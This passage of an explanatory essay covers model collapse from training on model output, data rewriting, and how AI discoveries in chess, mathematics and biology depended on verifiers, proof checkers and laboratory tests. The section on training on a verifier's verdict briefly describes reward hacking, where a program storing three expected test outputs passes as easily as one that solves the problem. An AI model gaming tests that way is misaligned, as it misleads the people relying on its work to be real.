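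Shumailov and colleagues tested for collapse in language models using OPT-125m, Meta's 125-million-parameter model. They fine-tuned it on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Then they cut the collection into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64. They fine-tuned the next model on these continuations, which together were the same size as the original collection.

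For one prompt about the builders of medieval church towers, the first model gave a muddled passage on revival architecture. The generation 5 model produced a long list of languages, and the generation 9 model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

The average results were less dramatic. Without any of the original text, perplexity rose from 20 to 28. It was 115 before any fine-tuning, so the later models had still learned much of the task. When every round included a random 10% of the original text, performance fell only slightly. However, those models also trained for ten passes instead of five, so the original text may not explain all of the difference.

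Later models generated more text to which the first model assigned a high probability, which fits the loss of rare values. But they also generated some text that the first model would never have produced, so they were adding errors of their own. Discouraging repeated phrases doubled the perplexity rather than helping.

Quality fell even though the prompts came from the original human-written articles, so prompting with human text isn't enough to prevent collapse. Continuing a passage is riskier than rewriting it, though, because the model has to invent what comes next.

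### Keeping the old data

In most of these experiments, each new dataset replaces the last. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argue that data is more likely to accumulate, because old web pages stay online when new ones appear. They trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a dataset of 470 million tokens of simple children's stories. Each model wrote a new dataset of the same size, and the next model trained either on that dataset alone or on all the datasets so far, including the original.

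| Model | Loss of first model | Loss of fourth model, data replaced | Loss of fourth model, data accumulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 2.39 | 1.74 |
| Llama 2, 12 million | 2.06 | 2.72 | 1.94 |
| Llama 2, 42 million | 1.90 | 2.52 | 1.76 |
| Llama 2, 126 million | 1.71 | 2.23 | 1.59 |

Accumulating data also increases the amount of training text. To check whether this explained the result, the researchers trained the GPT-2 model on a growing collection of purely synthetic stories, and the loss still rose to 2.18. So the original stories matter, or at least the older sets do.

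The way a model picks its words also matters. In one test, the researchers made GPT-2 favour its most probable words more strongly when generating text. With replacement, the loss then reached 5.82 by the fourth model and 9.85 by the tenth. With accumulation, it was 1.75, almost the same as before.

The falling losses do not show that the synthetic stories taught the models anything new. In another test, the researchers used only a fifth of the original stories, and repeating them worked better than adding unselected model output, even with less training in total. A model trained three times on these stories alone had a loss of 1.99, while the fourth model, trained once on the same stories and three synthetic sets, had a loss of 2.28.

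### A bound on the error

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved that accumulation limits the error in linear regression, which fits a weighted sum of some inputs to noisy data. With replacement, an earlier result by Dohmatob and colleagues gives the average error after n rounds as:

error = σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n

Here σ² is the variance of the noise, d is the number of inputs and T is the number of examples added per round. With accumulation, the error is:

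error = σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. By round i, the new examples make up only 1/i of the data, so their noise shifts the fitted weights 1/i as much as it would if the model were trained on them alone. The error depends on the square of that shift, so each round adds less error than the one before. The table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's error.

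| Rounds | Data replaced | Replaced by ever larger synthetic sets | Data accumulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.6 |

Language models are much more complicated than linear regression, and the guarantee doesn't always hold in other settings. In *When Models Don't Collapse*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) prove that under standard statistical assumptions, accumulation can prevent collapse even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero. But they also construct cases outside those assumptions where collapse happens arbitrarily quickly, even with the original data still in the training set.

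A bounded error can still be large. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites a 2024 finding by Kazdan and colleagues that accumulating synthetic data can leave the final model worse than one trained only on real data. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues found in *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?* that language models did worse as the synthetic share of their pretraining text increased.

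Even when error stays bounded, a model's output can lose less common details. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiment with photographs of faces, the faces generated with accumulation still varied in major features such as gender, but glasses and accessories seemed to disappear. The model could still reproduce glasses when given a photograph of someone wearing them, but it rarely included them when generating new faces. A language model could similarly retain a rare fact but almost never write it down, so a model trained on its output would have little chance to learn it.

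Gwern argues that collapse results don't apply to real training because developers never throw away all their real data and train only on random output. This is a fair objection to experiments that replace all the real data, and Live Science's *How can we prevent AI models from cannibalizing themselves* reports that no deployed system has collapsed. But developers do discard some real data. Gwern notes that OpenAI says it deleted GPT-3's original training data.

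### One real data point

In *Lost in Retraining*, Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025) studied exponential families, a class of simple statistical models that includes the bell curve and the coin flip. They found that adding one real data point in every round can be enough to prevent collapse, even if the model's own output vastly outnumbers it. *Physical Review Letters* published a later version of the paper in May 2026.

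Coin flips illustrate how training on a model's own output can eliminate variety, and how real data can restore it. Suppose a model estimates the share of heads from 1,000 flips, simulates 1,000 more using that estimate, and repeats. Eventually a round comes up all heads or all tails, and every later round will be the same. But if each round also includes one flip of the real coin, a model stuck on heads will eventually get a tails in its data. Its estimate then drops just below 100% heads, and it can produce tails again.

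But escaping from the extremes doesn't make the model accurate. For a coin, Jangjoo and colleagues' formula implies that in the long run, the probability density of the model's estimate h is proportional to:

h^(2mq − 1) × (1 − h)^(2m(1 − q) − 1)

Here q is the true share of heads and m is the number of real flips per round. The number of simulated flips doesn't appear in the formula, so one real flip still has an effect when there are millions of simulated ones. With a fair coin and one real flip per round, both exponents are zero, so the model's estimate is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%. With 100 real flips per round, the estimate stays within about 7 percentage points of the truth 95% of the time.

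Rare values do much worse. If the coin lands on heads only 1% of the time and the model gets one real flip per round, its estimate of the chance of heads is below 0.1% about 89% of the time. For most purposes the model has then lost the rare value, although it hasn't permanently collapsed.

King's College London's press release about the work, *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026), says that a single data point prevents collapse "in all cases". The 2025 version is more cautious, saying that the effect of outside data depends on the details of the model and the source of the data. It also reports that a prior, an assumption built into the model about which values are likely, prevented collapse in some models but not in one that counts random events.

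There are several reasons not to apply the result directly to language models. Jangjoo and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks have so many parameters that they work very differently from the models covered by classical statistics. The theory also suggests that without outside data, models with more parameters lose variety faster. Finally, a real coin flip helps a model estimate the only quantity it has to learn, but a language model has to represent an enormous number of separate facts, and a real document about tea doesn't help it learn the melting point of a compound.

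According to King's College London, the team has found similar behaviour in restricted Boltzmann machines, which are simple neural networks, and hopes to test larger ones next.

### Rewriting starts from a human document

When a developer uses a model to rewrite web pages, every new version starts from a page that a person wrote, so the process isn't a closed loop. This greatly reduces the risk of errors building up. Suppose each rewrite has a 10% chance of leaving out a melting point. If a model rewrites a page and then keeps rewriting its own latest version, the melting point has only a 35% chance of surviving ten rewrites. If the model instead makes ten separate versions of the original page, the melting point appears in nine of them on average.

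But those ten versions may share the same gaps. A model that drops a figure from a footnote once will probably drop it again, especially if it gets the same instructions. This matters most when the rewritten text replaces the original, as it did in the best of Moonshot's three tests for Kimi K2. If the original page stays in the training mix, the model being trained might still learn the missing figure, though perhaps from only one awkwardly worded exposure.

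Rewriting can also add errors, as both Yang and colleagues and Yu and Xiong found when they checked their models' output, though Yu and Xiong prevented most of them by training their rewriter to be faithful to the source. These checks covered mistakes in the new text but not facts missing from it, and there seems to be no published count of lost facts for a large rewritten collection. Better test scores don't show whether the facts were kept, because a rewriter could drop thousands of obscure measurements without affecting scores on tests of school science and common sense.

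A direct test would require fairly few resources. Researchers could list the names, dates and figures in a sample of pages and check how many remain in the rewritten versions, counting common and rare facts separately. They could also add invented facts to some pages before rewriting them, train one model on the originals and another on the rewrites, and ask both models about the invented facts.

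Rewriting may also narrow the range of text, as Kazdan and colleagues' results for REWIRE suggest. Asking for different formats may make the style more varied, but it won't restore a fact that the rewriter keeps leaving out.

The risk also grows if rewritten pages end up on the public web. A later developer could collect one, mistake it for human writing and rewrite it again, producing a copy of a copy instead of another version of the original. Shumailov and colleagues warn that nobody has a clear way to track model-written text across the web. They expect this to favour developers who collected their data before such text became common. Those developers can return to the original pages if they kept them.

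## How much contact with the world new knowledge has needed

Models that train only on their own output tend to get worse. AlphaZero trained only on games it had played against itself, yet it beat the best chess program of its day. Unlike those models, it had a very small external signal, because the rules of chess determined whether each game was a win, a draw or a loss, regardless of what AlphaZero had predicted.

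If Sutton is right that a learner has to act in the world, AI systems shouldn't make much progress outside games with signals this small. But they have since made discoveries with help from software tests, proof checkers, human readers and laboratories, so we can compare how much outside help each one needed.

### A win, a draw or a loss

AlphaZero's neural network takes a chess position and produces a probability p for each legal move. It also produces an estimate v of the final result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. It learns in three steps:

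1. Before each move, AlphaZero explores several hundred continuations, guided by the network. The moves it explores most get the highest probabilities in a new list, π.
2. It picks a move using π and carries on until the game ends with a result z, which is −1, 0 or 1.
3. Training adjusts the network to reduce the following quantity, plus a small penalty for large parameters:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p

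The first term makes the network better at judging who is winning. The second makes it favour, before any search, the moves it previously needed a search to find. The next games use the improved network, so the search gets better too.

For chess, this took nine hours and 44 million games. AlphaZero then played 1,000 games against Stockfish, winning 155 and losing 6.

The trained chess network had learned which positions are good and which moves are worth considering, all of which follows from the rules. Finzi and colleagues point out that the rules and the learning method are simple to describe, but the network they produce is large and plays better than any human.

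### Programs that a computer can score

A computer can score answers to many problems, though few have rules as complete as those of chess. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, starts with a working program and a second program that scores it. A language model proposes changes to the first program, the computer runs and scores each new version, and the best versions go into later prompts as examples to improve on. The model's weights stay the same, so anything new that AlphaEvolve finds is in the program it writes.

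In 1969 Volker Strassen found how to multiply two 2 × 2 tables of numbers with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method twice handles the 4 × 4 case with 7 × 7, or 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48 when the entries are complex numbers. Finding it required no physical measurements, and anyone can check it by expanding the formulas.

Researchers tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about three-quarters of them and beat it on about a fifth. Li and colleagues group it with two similar systems, FunSearch and LegoNE, whose improvements are also checked by a solver or a proof.

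AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for assigning jobs to the computers in Google's data centres, which recovered about 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. This needed more contact with the world than the multiplication method did, because the scoring program simulated the data centres using records of real workloads.

### Training on the verdict

Developers can also use automatic checks to change a model's weights. One way is to train only on the attempts that pass. Reinforcement learning with a verifier uses the failures too. For each attempt y at a problem x, the training step follows this rule:

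change in parameters ∝ (reward − baseline) × gradient of log p(y given x)

The reward is 1 if the verifier accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't. A common baseline is the average reward for a group of attempts at the same problem. If 4 out of 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25. Each success then has a weight of 0.75 and each failure a weight of −0.25, so training makes the successful answers more likely and the others less likely. If all 16 fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

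A verifier's pass-or-fail verdict carries very little information, on average about 0.8 bits when a quarter of attempts succeed and about 0.01 bits when one in a thousand does. Nearly all the information in a correct answer therefore comes from the model, and the verifier only helps to select the answer.

Li and colleagues argue that such a coarse signal is efficient. A model trained on a worked answer learns to reproduce that particular text, whereas a model trained on a verdict of "correct" is rewarded equally for any correct answer. The second model is therefore less likely to pick up incidental features of the wording, and what it learns carries over better to other subjects.

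The same coarseness also creates a problem that researchers call reward hacking, because training favours whatever is easiest to learn that earns the reward. If software tests cover only three inputs, a program that stores the three expected outputs passes as easily as one that solves the problem.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

If a model has to succeed occasionally before it can learn, reinforcement learning may only make it more reliable at things it could already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They gave models many attempts at each problem, before and after reinforcement learning, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The number of attempts matters because a hypothetical model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt would have about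 a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts.

| | Problem A, one attempt | Problem B, one attempt | Average, one attempt | Average, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 1% | 15.5% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model looks far better on one attempt, but it has lost the ability to solve problem B.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. Models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems on a single attempt, but the original models solved more when given tens or hundreds of attempts. With 128 attempts per problem on one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter model scored about 9 points higher before reinforcement learning than after it. A smaller model got 1,024 attempts at each of 30 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. After training, it failed four problems it had solved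 before and solved no new ones.

The AIME result is weaker evidence than it seems, because every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 and random guessing has a 64% chance of finding the right one within 1,024 attempts. Guessing doesn't explain everything, though. Yue and colleagues read the model's reasoning on some of the hardest problems and found at least one valid solution for most of them. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) later required correct reasoning as well as a correct answer, using another model as the judge. On that measure, the trained models stayed ahead even with many attempts.

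*ProRL* (2025), a paper from Nvidia, argues the opposite. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for over 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic and following instructions. Its score on a set of logic puzzles rose from about 4% to 59%, though part of that rise probably came from learning the format the puzzles require. The trained model also reliably solved some tasks that the original had failed on every attempt it was given. The gains were largest where the original model had been weakest, and on some mathematics tests the range of solvable problems didn't grow at all.

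The two sets of results are compatible. Mathematics problems are common in pretraining text, so a model may already produce, at least occasionally, most of the solutions it is capable of. It has had much less practice at unusual puzzles. Longer training also lets a model build on skills it learned earlier in the run, and a short run may end before this happens.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as an ability. A language model gives almost any text some probability, so in principle it can already write any proof. But if it would write a particular proof only once in 10³⁰ attempts, nobody would ever see it. Training that raised the chance to one in a hundred could be described as making the model "more reliable", but for anyone who wanted the proof, it would have created the ability to write it.

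### Mathematics in 2026

Software tests try a limited number of cases, whereas a proof covers all of them. Mathematicians increasingly write proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A model can use Lean to check its arguments without human help.

Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set, a collection of 68 open problems posed by Paul Erdős, is a fairly controlled test of how far AI can get without new contact with the world. AI solved two of them in a run with a fixed budget. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports a faster rate, with several Erdős problems solved each month. These can both be true, because outside a test people can choose the most promising problems and spend as much on them as they like.

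On 6 October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a much larger set of results from an unreleased model. OpenAI published 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of results. The model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, and OpenAI published the results it considered significant. We can't calculate a success rate from these numbers, because OpenAI may have left out some solutions. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

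OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing 722, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

By late November, about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but expects some to contain errors, possibly serious. He is mainly concerned about the results that have no Lean proof.

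On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis concerns how prime numbers are distributed, and mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859. On 21 November the communities that maintain Lean and its main mathematical library certified the proof as correct, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

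They ran several independent proof checkers. They also used two comparison tools to confirm that the code proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, not a weaker one, according to ASCII.jp's *Anthropicの数学者、AIとリーマン予想を証明か*. Alpöge admitted that he hadn't yet mastered the mathematics around the proof, and he plans to rewrite it so that people can follow it.

This is the clearest case of how much new knowledge a narrow signal can produce. No text stated whether the hypothesis was true, and settling it required no measurements of the world. But a person had to choose the problem and work with Claude for months, and outsiders can't tell from Alpöge's short note which ideas were his and which were the model's. The result doesn't contradict Sutton, who had already distinguished mathematics from knowledge of the empirical world.

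### What a proof checker can't decide

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a statement, but people still have to decide whether the statement is new, whether it matters and whether it means what its authors claim.

In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that "open" on the site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that GPT-5 had found papers Bloom had missed. This was useful, but the answers were rare facts already in the literature, and a proof checker would have accepted them as readily as new ones.

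A dispute over physics shows the problem of meaning. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI claimed to have proved the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics underlying physicists' account of the strong nuclear force. Proving its existence is one part of a famous prize problem. The physicist Peter Woit objected in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official description of the problem excludes the weak kind of existence that OpenAI had proved, unless the proof also establishes other properties. Woit is hostile to the whole announcement, but readers can check this objection against the published problem description.

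OpenAI also claimed to have constructed a "completion of the Standard Model", the current theory of particles and forces. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit replies that the construction has no Higgs field, an essential part of that model. In the earlier post, he adds that even with a Higgs field, this type of theory disagrees with experiment. The simplest theory of this type predicts that protons decay, and physicists have watched huge tanks of water for decades without seeing decays at the predicted rate. Lean can be used to confirm that such a theory is mathematically sound, but finding out that nature doesn't follow it required experiments.

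For the manuscripts without a Lean proof, human readers also have to judge correctness, which is slow. The mathematician Roland Bauerschmidt called some of the texts AI slop, while Hector Pasten found that the ones he looked at cited other people's work better. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

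Where no program can check an answer, developers can train a model on people's judgments or on those of a model applying fixed criteria. Li and colleagues say the standard must then stay fixed while the model being trained changes. They cite an Anthropic system in which one agent does the work and a separate, unchanging agent evaluates it. This worked much better than letting the same model do both.

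### Unpublished work

It is also hard to tell where a model's idea came from. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Two mathematicians who had been working on it, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, alleged that the company had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied this.

If the allegation were true, the result would be weaker evidence of what a model can discover with a proof checker. A similar dispute arose in biology the same month, and much more is public about what those researchers did.

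### An enzyme in the databases

Reverse transcriptases are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Biologists use them in many laboratory methods, and microbes and viruses carry a great many that nobody has studied. In *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (23 September 2026), Anthropic reported that its model had found an unusual group of these enzymes.

Anthropic's scientists gave Claude five examples of reverse transcriptases and told it to look for interesting new ones. About 950 agents spent 21 hours searching databases of genetic sequences and found more than 200,000 possible reverse transcriptases, which they narrowed to about 3,500 candidates and then to 20. One agent found that the DNA beside one of the genes repeated itself at regular intervals and that a gene for an unknown protein was close by. This arrangement occurs in jumbo phages, unusually large viruses that infect bacteria, and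 looks somewhat like CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues argue in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that ordinary software would have missed the repeats, because it sorts sequences by features chosen in advance and nobody had told it to look for these. The agents' records show that Claude spotted them by examining the DNA itself.

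The finding combines facts from several sources.

| What is known | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| The virus has this kind of enzyme, with a non-coding stretch of DNA beside it | A paper published in 2021 |
| The stretch is made of repeats, and similar viruses share the arrangement | DNA sequences in existing databases |
| The repeats produce many small RNA molecules during an infection | Raw data from an experiment published in 2022 |
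| They also produce small RNAs in *E. coli* bacteria, without the virus | Anthropic's own laboratory test |
| What the system does | Nobody knows |

Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* mentions the 2021 paper, and Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* mentions the two sources of RNA data.

Claude found the repeats without taking new measurements, much as Swanson linked fish oil to Raynaud's syndrome by noticing what the available evidence implied. But the databases Claude used exist only because people collected ocean water and soil and sequenced the DNA in them.

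### Four years in Copenhagen

A few days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same systems for four years. His account appears in a New York Times report, which The Irish Times republished as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). The group hadn't published its findings, but it had used Claude for three years to write code and draft papers. During that time, Mestre gave Claude drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about the enzymes.

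He also said his group had analysed the same 2022 infection data a year earlier, identified the repeated RNA genes and shared this with Claude. The newspaper reviewed messages and other records that seem to support his account of how he used Claude. Another biologist, Seth Shipman, said many people in the field knew about the systems.

Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any users' conversations, that its biologists had no access to them and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. Mestre told CNN that he couldn't show that Anthropic had taken his work. According to the CNN report, which Scripps News carried as *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he now thinks it more plausible that the search involved more prior knowledge and human direction than the company's description suggests.

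Claude quite possibly discovered the enzymes independently. Mestre first found them in 2022 while searching for new reverse transcriptases, which is roughly what Anthropic asked Claude to do. Anthropic's chief executive said that a Stanford team had independently described a comparable but distinct system, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. If several groups can find such systems in sequence data, a model probably can too.

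Some of the enzymes may also have appeared in public text, even if the repeats didn't. Mestre is a co-inventor on a 2023 patent filing that covers a number of reverse transcriptases, including the ones he found, and patent applications normally become public about 18 months after filing.

The records Anthropic has released don't show whether Claude found something that wasn't described in its training data. Outsiders would need to examine that data and the precise prompts, which the New York Times noted the scientists hadn't described. It is much more certain that the repeats were new to the published literature, since Mestre's own complaint is that his work on them was unpublished.

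Neither group, nor anyone else, has shown that the supposed enzyme copies RNA or that it uses the small RNAs from the repeats. To find out, someone will have to make the protein and test it with the RNA.

### Designs that had to be tested

Anthropic also used Claude to design small proteins that bind tightly to a chosen target, a common early step in developing a drug. Claude ran specialised software to propose shapes, tested them in simulation and picked the designs most likely to work. It got no scientific guidance after the first prompt. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, then made and tested the proteins.

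Of 1,320 designs, 354 (27%) bound to their targets, and 14 of the 15 targets had at least one working design. Anthropic puts the usual success rate at 10% to 15%, but this is a loose comparison because that rate comes from other people's work on a different mix of targets. A competition to design binders for the protein RBX1 allows a closer comparison. Entrants' designs had succeeded 3.7% of the time, while Claude's succeeded 40% of the time in its best setting, and its top design outperformed the winning entry.

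The 354 designs could bind before anyone tested them, so in a sense Claude had reached new facts about the world by calculation. But it had also proposed 966 designs that failed, and screening all the designs by computer hadn't let it tell the two groups apart. None of its 90 designs for MBP, a bacterial protein, was a confirmed success. For another target, TNFα, a model that Anthropic considers less capable succeeded while a stronger one failed, and the company isn't sure why.

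Each test result gave about 0.84 bits of information to someone who knew only the overall success rate. All 1,320 results together gave roughly 1,100 bits, about as much as 140 characters of plain text. Getting these results took weeks of laboratory work, and thousands of hours of computation on some of the most powerful chips available hadn't produced them.

Other recent AI designs also needed laboratory testing. Researchers at Stanford had AI models write hundreds of genomes for a virus that infects *E. coli*. In laboratory tests, 16 worked and three outcompeted the natural virus, according to an expert comment published by the Science Media Centre. In August 2026, Jennifer Doudna's team reported an AI-assisted design for an enzyme, unlike any in nature, that binds and cuts DNA, according to Fierce Biotech's *Nobel Laureate Jennifer Doudna enters AI protein design arena*. The team also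 had to make the protein to show that it worked.

In a smaller example, a measurement corrected a reasonable guess. Anthropic gave Claude the raw data from a test that shows how the hydrogen atoms in a compound are attached. Claude suspected that four peaks in the data came from hydrogens attached to nitrogen or oxygen and suggested adding heavy water, which should make such peaks shrink or vanish. The laboratory had already done this. Claude first reported that all four peaks had disappeared, then checked the data again and found that only two had.

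None of these cases established a new fact about the physical world without a measurement. The enzyme search came closest, but it relied on sequences that people had already measured. In the other cases, calculation reduced the number of experiments needed, sometimes by a lot, but researchers still used experiments to find out which predictions were right.

In all the protein and virus work described here, the laboratory tested finished designs. Silver and Sutton instead envision an agent that continually acts, observes and adjusts. People still carry out all the experiments in Anthropic's laboratory. Yuval Elani, a biochemical engineer at Imperial College London, told CNN that robots aren't close to doing the fiddly one-off tasks that a good student manages almost by instinct.

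Later models can still learn test results from text. Anthropic published its designs and the measurements, including the failures. The two largest public collections of such designs together hold about 5,700, and this campaign added nearly a quarter as many.
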